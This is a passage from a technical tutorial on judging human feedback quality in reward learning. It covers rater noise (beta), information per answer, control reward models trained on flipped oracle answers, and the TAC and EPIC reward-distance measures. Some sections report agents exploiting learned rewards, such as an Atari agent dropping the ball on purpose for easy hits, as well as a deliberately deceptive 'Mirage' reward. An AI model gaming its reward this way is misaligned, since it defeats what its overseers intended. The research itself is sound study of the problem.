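When simulated people followed the Bradley-Terry model or its equivalent for the other kinds of feedback, the learner that fitted beta did about as well as one given the correct value. It did much better than a learner that assumed a beta of 1 when the people were noisier than a beta of 1 implies. The average error in the fitted beta was 0.05 to 0.06, depending on the kind of feedback. Such precision can't be counted on with every rater, because for someone with a beta of 1, even 20 ideally chosen comparisons leave a margin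 of about 0.7 either way.

The researchers also simulated people with systematic biases, whose behavior doesn't fit the model at any beta. Fitting beta to demonstrations still helped with myopia (too much weight on immediate rewards) and with a bias towards extreme moments. With both biases at once, regret was 0.37 for the learner that assumed a beta of 1, 0.11 for the one with the fitted beta, and 0.05 for one that knew the biases exactly. Fitting didn't help with optimism, an exaggerated belief that good outcomes will happen. The best-fitting beta for an optimistic person varied between reward functions, so a value measured under the calibration rewards was a poor estimate for the next reward function.

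A good fit wasn't enough either. People with extreme myopia matched the model closely and had a stable beta, but the learner with the fitted beta still did worse than the one given the bias. Such people behave much the same under many different rewards, so their behaviour doesn't show which one is the true reward.

Seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons under each of five known rewards. The researchers fitted beta to the answers under four of the rewards and tested the learner on the fifth, repeating this for each reward, for 35 trials in total. Fitting beta improved the results for demonstrations (p = 0.02), and the improvement was largest when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to ask for (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), because the participants made very few mistakes on them.

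The interface explains much of this pattern. During demonstrations the grid advanced six steps a second, and the robot kept sliding if the participant didn't press a key. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see how many steps each route took on each colour, so they could work out the better route by arithmetic. People who judge video clips by eye are likely to make more mistakes, and a measured beta should matter more for them. All 35 trials come from the same seven people, which is a small sample for drawing conclusions about people in general.

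### Why overestimating beta does more harm

In the simulations, assuming a beta that was too high led to much worse results than assuming one that was too low. Ghosal and colleagues give three propositions to explain this.

1. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever beta the learner assumes.
2. The higher the assumed beta, the more confident the learner becomes. At zero, answers don't change its beliefs at all. As beta grows, the probability concentrates on the few reward functions under which the person's choice was the best one.
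3. If the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed beta rises.

The first proposition is stated too strongly. The proof considers the reward of the chosen option but omits the rewards of the alternatives, which also appear in the formula. If A's true reward is 0.5 higher than B's, the probability of choosing A is 62% at a beta of 1. Under a rival reward function where the difference is 1, the probability is 73%, so the rival fits a choice of A better. A weaker claim still holds, and it is enough for the argument about comparisons. Under the true reward, every correct answer has a probability of at least one half at any assumed beta, so correct answers can't rule out the true reward.

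A numerical example illustrates the other two propositions. Suppose two candidate rewards are equally likely, one scoring A 2 points above B and the other scoring B 2 points above A. If the first is the true reward and the rater's beta is 1, the rater has a 12% chance of wrongly picking B. After that mistake, a learner that assumes the correct beta assigns 88% probability to the wrong reward. A learner that assumes a beta of 0.5 assigns it 73%, and one that assumes 5 assigns it 99.995%. The first two can recover after a few more answers, but the third will act as if the wrong reward were certain.

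Later work on demonstrations supports the advice to guess a low beta. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained a learner with four assumed values of beta on demonstrators of four skill levels. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when the assumed beta was below the demonstrator's true value.

Ghosal and colleagues found that assuming too low a beta increased the error in the inferred reward function's numbers, measured against the true ones, even though the resulting behaviour was about as good. Regret doesn't measure this error, so getting beta right matters more for comparing reward functions directly than for learning a good policy.

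The results also depend on Ghosal and colleagues' choice to normalize the candidate rewards to the same overall size. A neural network can learn rewards of any size. If it is trained with a beta of 1 and the rater's beta is 0.5, it can fit the answers equally well by learning rewards half as large as the true ones, which rank behaviour identically. A wrong beta matters more when the network learns from several raters at once, because no single change of scale can correct for both a careful rater and a careless one.

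### How much information an answer carries

Error rates don't translate directly into usefulness. If both answers to a question are equally likely beforehand, and the rater errs with probability e whichever is right, one answer carries

1 − H(e) bits, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

A rater who is never wrong provides one bit of information per answer. An error rate of 10% reduces this to 0.53 bits and an error rate of 27% reduces it to 0.16, so information falls much faster than accuracy. At an error rate of 50%, the answers provide no information. A rater who is wrong 90% of the time also provides 0.53 bits per answer, provided the experimenter knows this and reverses the answers. The experimenter can find this out by comparing the answers with the known reward.

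Anna's answers carry 0.16 bits on the hard pairs and 0.47 on the easy ones, an average of 0.31, while Ben's carry 0.29 on both. The two raters are equally accurate overall, but Anna's answers are slightly more informative because her mistakes are concentrated on pairs the experimenter knows are hard, so the learner can give her answers on those pairs less weight.

The formula also suggests that even poor answers are worth keeping, as long as they are right more than half the time and the learner doesn't give them too much weight. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports results consistent with this. Answers that labellers gave with low confidence were less useful for training than confident ones, but leaving them out made the reward model less accurate. Leaving out answers from the labellers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either.

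### Expected information gain

The formula above applies only when the two answers are equally likely. If a learner is already 95% sure which answer is right, even a perfect rater provides just 0.29 bits. Expected information gain covers the general case. It is the average amount by which an answer will reduce the uncertainty about which reward function is the true one, measured before anyone has given the answer:

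expected information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | reward)

The first term is the uncertainty about what the rater will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the reward were known, which comes only from the rater's noise. The learner can calculate both from the candidate rewards and the model of the rater, without recalculating the probability of each candidate reward for every possible answer.

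Suppose again that there are two equally likely candidates and that the rater's beta is 1. If A is ahead by 2 under one candidate and B is ahead by 2 under the other, the question has an expected gain of 0.47 bits. If A is ahead under both, by 2 and by 4, the expected gain is only 0.03 bits, which comes from the small difference between the candidates in how often the rater would make a mistake. Noise can remove almost all the value of a good question, and for a rater with a beta of 0.1, the expected gain from the first question drops to 0.007 bits.

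Ghosal and colleagues found that a demonstration provides more information than a comparison only when the person giving it is fairly rational. Demonstrations can be more informative because someone who chooses one route implicitly rejects all the others. But when the same low beta applied to both kinds of feedback, the best available comparison provided more information than the best demonstration.

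They explain the reversal with a toy problem, and a simplified version shows the arithmetic. Suppose the reward depends on one of four colours, which the person either likes or dislikes, so there are eight possible reward functions, all equally likely. Each colour has ten routes. One earns 2 points if the person likes the colour and loses 2 if the person dislikes it, and another does the opposite. Four more routes of each kind earn or lose only half a point. Routes for the other three colours earn nothing.

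A perfectly rational person who can demonstrate any of the 40 routes will choose the best one, which identifies the reward and provides 3 bits. A comparison between the two strong routes for one colour provides only 0.25 bits, because three times out of four the person doesn't care about that colour and picks at random. With a beta of 0.1, the demonstration provides about 0.002 bits and the comparison 0.007. The demonstrator now chooses almost at random from 40 routes, most of which are mild and reveal little. The comparison offers only two routes, and their rewards differ as much as possible when the person cares about that colour.

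In Ghosal and colleagues' own version, the two kinds of feedback were equally informative at a beta of about 1. This crossover point depends on the task. A comparison is more likely to be about the wrong colour when there are many colours, and a demonstration is more likely to be uninformative when there are many mild routes.

Beta therefore affects both which questions a learner should ask and how it should interpret the answers. Ghosal and colleagues tested these two uses separately by giving the learner the correct beta for one and a default value for the other. In one simulation, comparisons were very reliable (a beta of 10) and demonstrations very noisy (0.1), and the default was 1 for both. The correct beta mattered more for choosing questions, because without it the learner underestimated the reliability of comparisons. In another simulation, the default was 10 for all three types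 of feedback, but the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for emergency stops. With the default, the learner still correctly asked mostly for demonstrations but overestimated their reliability, so the correct beta mattered more for interpreting the answers.

Ghosal and colleagues' calculations leave out the time and mental effort that each kind of feedback takes, so a kind that provides more bits per answer may still provide fewer bits per minute.

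## Training reward models on human answers and on control answers

The checks so far measure the raters' answers themselves. How much a reward model learns from those answers also depends on the number of answers, the network and the pattern of mistakes. The next step is therefore to train a reward model on the answers and compare the learned reward with the true reward.

The human-trained model's accuracy alone reveals little about the quality of the answers. Suppose the model from the small study ranks 86% of the held-out pairs of segments in the same order as the true reward. Its errors on the other 14% could come from the raters' mistakes, or from having too few training pairs (1,890) or too small a network. If the data or the network is the limit, a model trained on perfect answers might reach only 87%, and the raters' mistakes would have lowered accuracy by just one percentage point.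 The experimenter can measure this effect by training control models, which differ from the human-trained model only in the answers they learn from.

### Building the controls

One control reward model learns from the oracle labeller's answers to the same pairs, with the same network and training settings. For the other controls, a program reverses a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of those answers. The rates stay below 50% because the answers would carry no information at that point.

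Small differences between the human and control training sets can bias the comparison. In the small study, all 20 raters answered each of the 90 common pairs, but the oracle labeller answers each pair only once. The human training set should therefore contain one randomly chosen rater's answer to each common pair. A majority vote would usually be more accurate than a single answer, so using it would make the raters look better than they are.

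The human-trained and control models must also use the same training formula. Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues both assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues replaced the Bradley-Terry probability P with 0.9P + 0.05 during training. This caps the probability at 95%, which limits the effect of a mistaken answer on an obvious pair. Since random answers are right half the time, the assumption corresponds to flipping 5% of the answers. If the experimenter made this allowance only for the human-trained model, it would differ from the controls in both the source of its answers and its training formula.

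Training also involves chance because a network starts from random weights, so the experimenter can train every model five times and average the results, choosing new answers to flip each time. To see how much the result depends on who took part, the experimenter can train the model on the human answers 20 more times, leaving out a different rater each time. Neither step takes more of the raters' time.

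### Reading off the two equivalence figures

The table gives invented results for the small study. Each percentage is the share of held-out pairs that the model ranks correctly. More careful distance measures can replace this simple score.

| Answers used for training (invented data) | Number of answers | Held-out pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,890 | 86% |
| Oracle | 1,890 | 94% |
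| Oracle, 10% flipped | 1,890 | 92% |
| Oracle, 20% flipped | 1,890 | 88% |
| Oracle, 30% flipped | 1,890 | 81% |
| Oracle, 40% flipped | 1,890 | 68% |
| Oracle | 945 | 90% |
| Oracle | 470 | 85% |
| Oracle | 240 | 79% |

The equivalent error rate is the share of flipped answers at which a control model scores the same as the human-trained model. The human-trained model scored 86%, which is between the scores of the controls with 20% of answers flipped (88%) and 30% flipped (81%). Linear interpolation between these two controls gives an equivalent error rate of about 23%.

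The equivalent number of oracle answers is the number of error-free answers needed to train a reward model to the same score as the human answers. The model trained on 1,890 human answers scored 86%, a fifth of the way from the 85% reached with 470 oracle answers to the 90% reached with 945. Each doubling of the data adds a few points, so a fifth of that gap corresponds to about a fifth of a doubling, which gives 470 × 2^0.2, or about 540 oracle answers. Each human answer was therefore worth about 0.29 of an oracle answer.

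Both figures are approximate. If the human score is uncertain by one point either way, the equivalent error rate could be anywhere from 21% to 24%, and the equivalent number of answers could be anywhere from 470 to 620.

The equivalent number of answers is useful for planning. To match a model trained on 945 oracle answers, the experimenter would need about 3,300 human answers, if each additional answer is as useful as the earlier ones. If the raters all make the same mistakes, more answers will only repeat them, and collecting more may never be enough.

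The equivalent error rate is most useful when compared with the error rate from the direct check. Suppose the raters contradicted the oracle labeller on only 16% of the training pairs, but their mistakes did as much damage as random flips on 23% of pairs. This would suggest that many of the mistakes followed a pattern, which the reward model learned as if it were part of the task.

Without such a pattern, human mistakes should harm the reward model less than the same number of flips. People err mostly on close pairs, as Anna did, while flips, like Ben's mistakes, are equally common on easy and hard pairs. As *Residual Reward Models* (2025) points out, flips produce answers that no reward function can explain. Suppose two segments differ by 5 units of return. A rater with a beta of 1 picks the better one 99.3% of the time, but flipping 10% of the answers lowers this to 89.5%, which under the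 formula implies a difference of only 2.1. The same flips shrink a difference of 0.5 only to 0.4. Because flips shrink large differences proportionally more than small ones, rescaling the rewards can't undo the distortion.

### The comparisons of 2017

Christiano and colleagues compared human answers with oracle answers on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. For each robot task, they trained agents on 700 human answers or on 350, 700 or 1,400 oracle answers. They also trained agents directly on the true reward. As in the small study, they left the penalty for effort out of the true reward.

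Depending on the robot task, 700 human answers were as useful as 350 to 700 oracle answers. Agents trained with 1,400 oracle answers did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward itself. The researchers suggest that the reward learned from those answers was easier to learn from because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward.

People answered 5,500 questions for each Atari game. On most games, agents trained on these answers did as well as agents trained on the same number of oracle answers, or slightly worse. They often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer oracle answers. The paper is inconsistent about the size of these smaller sets, giving 350 to 1,400 answers in one sentence and 3,300 in the results. The second figure is exactly 40% below 5,500.

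If training a reward model on 5,500 human answers works as well as training it on 3,300 perfect ones, each human answer provides 60% as much information as a perfect one. That corresponds to an error rate of about 8% under the formula for the information in an answer. The estimate is rough because the formula assumes that both answers to every question are equally likely beforehand.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that, besides mistakes, disagreements between contractors working on the same run and their uneven pace of work may have contributed to the shortfall. If a contractor answers hundreds of questions in one sitting, those questions all concern the agent's behaviour at that stage of training, whereas the oracle labeller answers at a steady rate. A control for uneven pace would give oracle answers at the times when people gave theirs.

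In the game Q\*bert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level. The researchers suspect this is because short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

### Four sources of error

A year later, Ibarz and colleagues studied how training can fail in nine Atari games. An agent trained on oracle answers can play badly because the reward model hasn't fitted the answers or because the agent hasn't managed to maximize the learned reward. With human answers, the rater may also make labelling mistakes or want something other than a high score.

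| Source of error | How to isolate it |
|---|---|
| The reward model fits badly | Compare the oracle-trained reward model with the true reward |
| The agent fails to maximize the learned reward | Check whether the agent plays badly even though the oracle-trained reward model is accurate |
| Raters mislabel pairs | Compare agents trained on oracle answers with and without flips |
| Raters have a different goal | Compare the human-trained agent with one trained on oracle answers that contain as many errors |

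The agents began by imitating recordings of an expert player and then learned from comparisons of clips lasting 1.7 seconds. The sets had 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 answers. Contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning supplied human answers for the two largest sizes.

In most games the oracle-trained reward model followed the true reward reasonably well, so the researchers ruled out a bad fit as the main problem. The training loss, which measures how well the model reproduces the labeller's answers, can be misleading, so they didn't rely on it. In the racing game Enduro, the loss was more than four times its theoretical minimum, yet the agent played well. The score in Enduro rises continuously with the car's speed, so the oracle labeller often picked a winner between two almost identical clips. The reward model didn't learn these tiny differences, but it did learn that crashes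 lower the score.

In the submarine game Seaquest, an agent trained on the true reward was not a sufficient control. It scored about 12,400, while an agent trained on oracle answers scored about 500. The researchers had replaced the end-of-game signal with a small penalty, and the agent earned more by staying underwater to shoot than it lost by running out of air. Comparisons also failed to convey how many more points the game gives for rescuing divers than for shooting. An experimenter who compared a human-trained agent only with the one trained on the true reward would wrongly blame the raters for a gap that appears even with oracle answers.

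Human and oracle answers led to similar scores in most games, but human answers led to higher scores in Beamrider and clearly lower ones in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Ibarz and colleagues put the contractors' mislabelling rate at 5% to 10%, and trained more agents on oracle answers with different error rates. Errors at the contractors' rate made little difference in most games, so mislabelling can't explain the poor results in Breakout and Pong. Judging by the reward models trained on human answers, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the agent sometimes dropped the ball on purpose to get an easy hit after the restart.

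In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player explores a dangerous underground maze, the contractors' mistakes and their preferences both hurt the agent's performance. Error rates of 5% to 10% were enough to cause serious harm. The contractors also penalized deaths, which the game's score ignores, and the agent became passive.

This game is sensitive to errors partly because points are rare. In most pairs, neither clip earns any points, so the right answer is a tie. Suppose 95% of the 6,800 pairs are ties. Then only 340 pairs show what earns points, and a rater who sees a difference in 5% of the ties adds 323 false preferences. A control that flips only clear answers would not reproduce these errors, and reversing a tie has no effect. The experimenter should also turn some ties into random preferences when ties are common.

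The paper doesn't explain how the researchers counted mislabelled pairs. If they compared the contractors' answers with the score, they would have counted a contractor's deliberate choice to penalize a death as a mistake. Mislabelling would then be harder to distinguish from pursuing a different goal than the table suggests.

### One human run against several oracle runs

In both studies, each human result came from a single run, while the oracle results were averages of five runs on the robot tasks and three on the Atari games. A single run can be unusually good or bad by chance. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, the gap between one run and an average of three has to exceed about 23 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A single human run also gives no estimate of how much human runs vary.

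Repeating the human runs would have taken a lot of labeling time. Ibarz and colleagues assume a pace of 750 answers an hour, so 6,800 answers take about nine hours. Each new run needs new answers because the questions come from an agent that is still learning. Another advantage of a fixed set of recordings is that one round of human answers is enough for any number of training runs.

The human and oracle conditions differed in other ways too. In the 2018 experiments, the oracle labeller answered after every round of training, while people answered about every six hours, or once in 12 rounds. The plots of learned against true reward use the most successful oracle-trained model, which had also received 1,000 automatic preferences for the expert's play. The human-trained model came from the only run available and received none of these preferences. These choices favour the oracle, so the plots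 may exaggerate the effect of using people.

### When human answers do better

If the human-trained model does better than the control with no errors, it has no equivalent error rate, and the equivalent number of oracle answers is larger than the human set. This happened in the Ant experiments mentioned earlier, where the raters' preference for an upright robot was more helpful than the bonus for staying upright in Ant's standard reward.

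Human answers also did better in Enduro, where an agent acting at random rarely overtakes another car and so has little chance to learn that overtaking earns points. The raters tended to reward any progress towards passing a car. Rewarding intermediate progress like this is called reward shaping, and with it the agent scored higher than one trained by the same method on the true reward.

These raters were not more accurate than the oracle labeller. A rater who prefers a car that is catching up over a car that has just scored is wrong under the true reward, but the answer can still help the agent. The equivalence figures measure how useful answers are for training, so an experimenter should report them with the agreement rate.

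Shaping can also go wrong. The contractors in the 2018 study had instructions to judge only the outcome they could see, but Ibarz and colleagues found that they preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. As a result, the agent got stuck repeating unproductive behaviour instead of exploring more.

### Simulated raters with more realistic mistakes

Random flips imitate human error only crudely. Lee and colleagues' simulated raters provide a wider range of controls. Suppose clip A earns rewards of 3, 1 and 0 in its three steps, for a return of 4, and clip B earns 0, 1 and 2, for a return of 3.

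| Simulated rater | Rule | Answer for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle labeller | Picks the higher return | A |
| Random | Follows the Bradley-Terry model with a beta of 1 | A 73% of the time, B 27% |
| Mistaken | Picks the higher return, then reverses 10% of answers | A 90% of the time, B 10% |
| Short-sighted | Gives each step half the weight of the next one | B |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both returns are below 5 | None |
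| Undecided | Answers "equal" if the returns differ by less than 2 | Equal |

The short-sighted rater represents someone who mainly remembers how a clip ended. Halving the weight with each step back from the end gives A a total of 1.25 and B a total of 2.5. Lee and colleagues used a milder version, in which each step has 90% of the weight of the next, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip have 65% of the total weight. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues tested stronger versions in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024). In the strongest, each step has 30% of the weight of the next, and the last step alone has about 70% of the total.

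Lee and colleagues changed one property of the oracle labeller at a time, so they could attribute any change in performance to that property. They trained agents on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with two learning algorithms and ten runs for each result. Agents learned fairly well from the oracle labeller and from the skipping and undecided raters, but often did badly with the random and mistaken ones. Wrong answers did more damage than missing or undecided ones, which is a reason to let raters skip a pair or declare a tie instead of making them guess.

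On the harder walking task, which uses a four-legged robot called Quadruped, the skipping and undecided raters sometimes produced better agents than the oracle labeller did. An answer of "equal" shows that two returns are close, which a forced choice cannot show. If raters may declare ties, the experimenter should include a control labeller that can declare them too. Otherwise people could outperform the oracle labeller because they had an extra option.

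An experimenter can also fit a simulated rater to the people in the study, using the direct check of their answers to set beta, the rate of slips on easy pairs and the threshold for a tie. The simulated rater then answers the same pairs, and a control model is trained on its answers. If the human-trained model does as well as this control, the fitted errors can explain its distance from the oracle-trained model. If it does worse, the raters are doing something the simulation leaves out. They may be applying a different goal, or making errors that depend on features of the behaviour, such as how similar two clips look. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates errors of this second kind.

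### Controls in recent work

Researchers now often combine the simulated mistakes. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies all five types to every question. A short-sighted simulated rater may skip the pair or call it equal, and otherwise chooses between the two with Bradley-Terry probabilities. A program then flips some of the answers. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) adapted the same five types to good-or-bad labels for single clips, and applied one randomly chosen type to each label. They report that their two settings altered 16% and 28% of the labels. These percentages can be compared with the rate of simple flips in other controls and with the error rate of real raters. They used only scripted users and left human preferences to future work.

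*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites findings that human labellers disagree about 25% of the time and that training can suffer seriously when even 10% of labels are wrong. If two raters make independent mistakes at the same rate, 25% disagreement means that each is wrong on about 15% of pairs. Controls with 10% and 20% of answers flipped would bracket that error rate, and the control with 30% flipped would overstate it.

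Few of these studies also include real human answers. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, ran their main experiments on simulated answers, of which roughly 5% to 15% were wrong. None of the five methods they tested predicted crowd workers' answers well, which they attribute to differences in what the workers preferred.

More frequent errors would also make answers harder to predict. These experiments measured prediction by average log-likelihood, the negative of the cross-entropy loss. If answers are wrong on a random 10% of pairs, even a perfect model can't score above −0.33. At 30%, the limit is −0.61, close to the −0.69 that a model gets by guessing, so simulated answers with 30% wrong would be a useful control. If the methods still recovered the true reward from those answers but not from the crowd workers', differing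 preferences would be the more likely explanation.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme mismatch. In two datasets of a simulated hand manipulating a pen, human labels contradicted the true reward 60% and 55% of the time. Random guessing would contradict it about half the time. Unless the count includes ties, random mistakes can't explain the 60%, and controls with up to 40% of their answers flipped wouldn't resemble these labels. Either the raters were judging by something else, or the reward function doesn't capture what makes one attempt look better than another.

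Yang and colleagues also trained agents on simulated answers with increasing error rates, but with the Quadruped robot instead of the hand. Performance dropped as the error rate approached 50%. The same error rate can affect tasks very differently, as Montezuma's Revenge showed, so the Quadruped results can't be used to work out which simulated error rate matches the human labels on the pen task.

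## Comparing the learned reward with the true reward

The equivalence figures are based on the share of held-out pairs that a reward model ranks in the same order as the true reward. A reward model that would train a perfect policy can still lose points on this measure, and small and large errors count equally. Other measures avoid one or both of these problems, but they require more knowledge of the task.

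### Plain measures on held-out behaviour

For each of the 200 held-out segments in the small study, the experimenter plots the predicted return against the true return. If the points lie close to a rising straight line, the model is good. A rising curve means the model ranks the segments correctly but gets the sizes of the differences wrong. A separate cluster of points often comes from one kind of behaviour that the raters overvalued or undervalued, so those segments are worth watching first.

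A useful measure has to ignore scale and offset, but subtracting one reward from the other doesn't. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that subtraction can also make opposite rewards look alike. For example, rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the same success are almost equal but favour opposite behaviour. The offset doesn't affect which behaviour is favoured only if all episodes have the same length. If a robot's episode ends when it falls, adding a large constant to the reward at every step gives it a reason to stand still and stay upright.

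Pearson correlation ignores scale and offset, so it is 1 whenever the points lie on a rising straight line. Rank correlation replaces the returns with their ranks, so it also ignores the sizes of the differences. Suppose three segments have true returns of 0, 1 and 10, and the model predicts 0, 9 and 10. The rank correlation and the pair accuracy are perfect, but the Pearson correlation is only 0.65. The error matters if the agent must choose between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst. The gamble is worth 5 on average under both rewards. The middle outcome is worth only 1 under the true reward, so the agent should gamble, but an agent maximizing the learned reward would take the middle outcome because its predicted return is 9.

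Pair accuracy also needs a rule for ties. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), includes one:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rewards put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the learned reward, and Y is the number tied only under the true reward. TAC ranges from −1 to 1. Without ties, it equals twice the pair accuracy minus 1, so the human-trained model's 86% accuracy corresponds to a TAC of 0.72.

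The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) was designed to compare a reward function with a person's preferences. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights in the reward for a simulated moon landing. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of runs if the practitioner had seen TAC scores, and in 20% if not. The size of that benefit is very uncertain because one group had six people and the other had five.

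The same formula can compare two reward functions. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses it to score learned rewards against the true reward, because training policies would take too much computation in the environments it studies. The paper also argues that TAC tests how the learned reward ranks all the recorded behaviour, whereas a trained policy tests only the behaviour that the learned reward ranks highest. That is an advantage for judging feedback quality, since raters judge poor behaviour too.

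### Rewards that look different but favour the same policy

Two rewards can differ by more than scale and offset and still favour the same policy. The best-known case is potential shaping, which gives every state a number, called its potential, and adds a term to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

new reward = old reward + γ × potential(s′) − potential(s)

Here γ is the discount, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The added terms cancel because the potential gained on entering a state is lost on leaving it. In the long run only the potential of the starting state remains, and the agent can't change where it started, so the best policy stays the same.

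Suppose a world has two states, A and B, and the agent chooses its next state at each step. The discount factor is 0.5. The true reward is 1 for ending a step in B and 0 otherwise. The shaped copy uses a potential of 0 at A and 4 at B. A third reward function, "entry only", rewards moving from A to B but not staying in B.

| Move | True reward | Shaped copy | Entry only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
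| A to B | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B to A | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| B to B | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Correlation with the true reward | 1 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The shaped copy gives the agent a reward of −1 for every step it stays in B, but −4 for leaving, so the best policy is still to go to B and stay there. Under the entry-only reward, the best policy is to repeatedly leave and re-enter B. Starting from A, this earns a true discounted return of 1.33 instead of 2. The correlations of 0.60 and 0.58 are nearly equal, even though the shaping is harmless and the entry-only change is harmful.

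Pair accuracy can also penalize a learned reward that would train a perfect policy. The true reward distinguishes four pairs of moves, and the shaped copy gets one of them wrong by ranking the move from A to A above the move from B to B. Its accuracy is 75% and its TAC is 0.41, although a policy trained on it would be perfect. Comparing whole episodes that all start in the same state avoids this problem if the episodes are long enough or also end in the same state. Comparing short segments does not, because they start and end in many different states.

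Human raters can produce shaped rewards. The raters in Enduro probably did, because they rewarded progress towards passing a car, although their reward may not have had exactly this form.

### How EPIC removes shaping

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a measure that ignores potential shaping as well as scale and offset. The calculation has three steps.

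1. Canonicalise both rewards, which means converting each to a standard form that is the same for all its shaped copies:

   C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × M(s′) − M(s) − γ × M

R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′. M(s) is the average reward for steps out of s, with the action and next state drawn at random, and M is the average over all starting states as well. The next step is to compute the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen collection of steps, called the coverage distribution. The distance between the rewards is √((1 − ρ) / 2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

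The first step works because raising the potential of s by 1 lowers both M(s) and the reward for every step out of s by 1, so subtracting M(s) cancels the change. The term with M(s′) likewise cancels a change in the potential of the state the agent enters.

In the two-state world, with all four moves weighted equally, the shaped copy averages 1.5 for moves out of A, −2.5 for moves out of B and −0.5 overall. Its canonical reward for moving from A to B is 3 + 0.5 × (−2.5) − 1.5 − 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.5. The true reward's canonical value for this move is also 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.5.

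| Move | True reward, canonical | Shaped copy, canonical | Entry only, canonical |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| A to B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| B to A | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.125 |
| B to B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.125 |
| Correlation with the true reward | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| EPIC distance from the true reward | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |

The shaped copy is now identical to the true reward, and the entry-only reward is clearly different.

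Realistic tasks have too many states to average over, so Gleave and colleagues estimated the averages from random samples. A quick version took 17 seconds for 25 comparisons, with 95% confidence intervals no wider than about 0.02. They estimate that training policies for the same rewards would have taken over four hours.

### What Gleave and colleagues found

One experiment used hand-written rewards for a point that moves along a line towards a target. EPIC gave distances below 0.001 for pairs of rewards that differed only by shaping. For one of these pairs, the distance computed in the same way from the correlation of whole-episode returns was 0.56, because the episodes started in different places.

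Another experiment used learned rewards in a maze where the agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. The researchers trained four reward models on data generated from the true reward, so no human error was involved. One model learned from the true reward values and one from comparisons. The other two used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from demonstrations. The researchers also wrote a deceptive reward, Mirage, which matches the true reward except near a spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. They computed every distance using steps from each of three sources.

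| Reward | Random actions | Expert | Mixture of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from true reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | below 0.001 | 0.397 |

The four learned rewards rank in the same order in every column, and agents trained on the two closest to the true reward did far better than agents trained on the other two. The result for comparisons is encouraging for tests of human feedback because it shows how small the distance can be when the answers are perfect. But training used new comparisons for every batch, far more than human raters could supply.

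Gleave and colleagues also proved a limit on regret, the true return lost by acting on the learned reward:

regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward, and K is chosen so that no step is more than K times as common under either reward's best policy as in the coverage distribution. The bound guarantees that regret goes to zero as the distance does, even in an environment with different transition dynamics, but it is too loose to give a useful estimate of regret. With a discount of 0.99, a K of 10, a reward of size 1 and a distance of 0.05, the bound on regret is 800, although the returns of any two policies can differ by at most 200 if every step earns either 1 or −1.

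EPIC can also reveal differences that a policy test would miss. In a small grid, two rewards had the same best route as long as every move succeeded, but their EPIC distance was 0.27. One of them heavily penalized a cliff beside the route. When moves could slip sideways, the best policy under that reward took a detour.

### Choosing which steps to compare

The deceptive Mirage reward shows why the coverage distribution matters. An expert never goes near the false goal, so Mirage looks as good as the true reward when the comparison uses only expert steps. The mixture reveals the difference because its random actions stray from the expert's route after passing the wall. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend covering a broad range of plausible steps.

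They also tried four deliberately bad choices of steps. When all the steps came from a tiny square away from the goal, the reward model trained on true reward values fell from first to third among the four learned rewards. The paper says that only one of the four choices changed the ranking, but its figures show that the two AIRL rewards changed places under another.

Held-out recordings also may not include the behaviour of an agent trained on the learned reward. After training the agent, the experimenter can add recordings of its behaviour to the held-out set and compare the learned and true rewards again.

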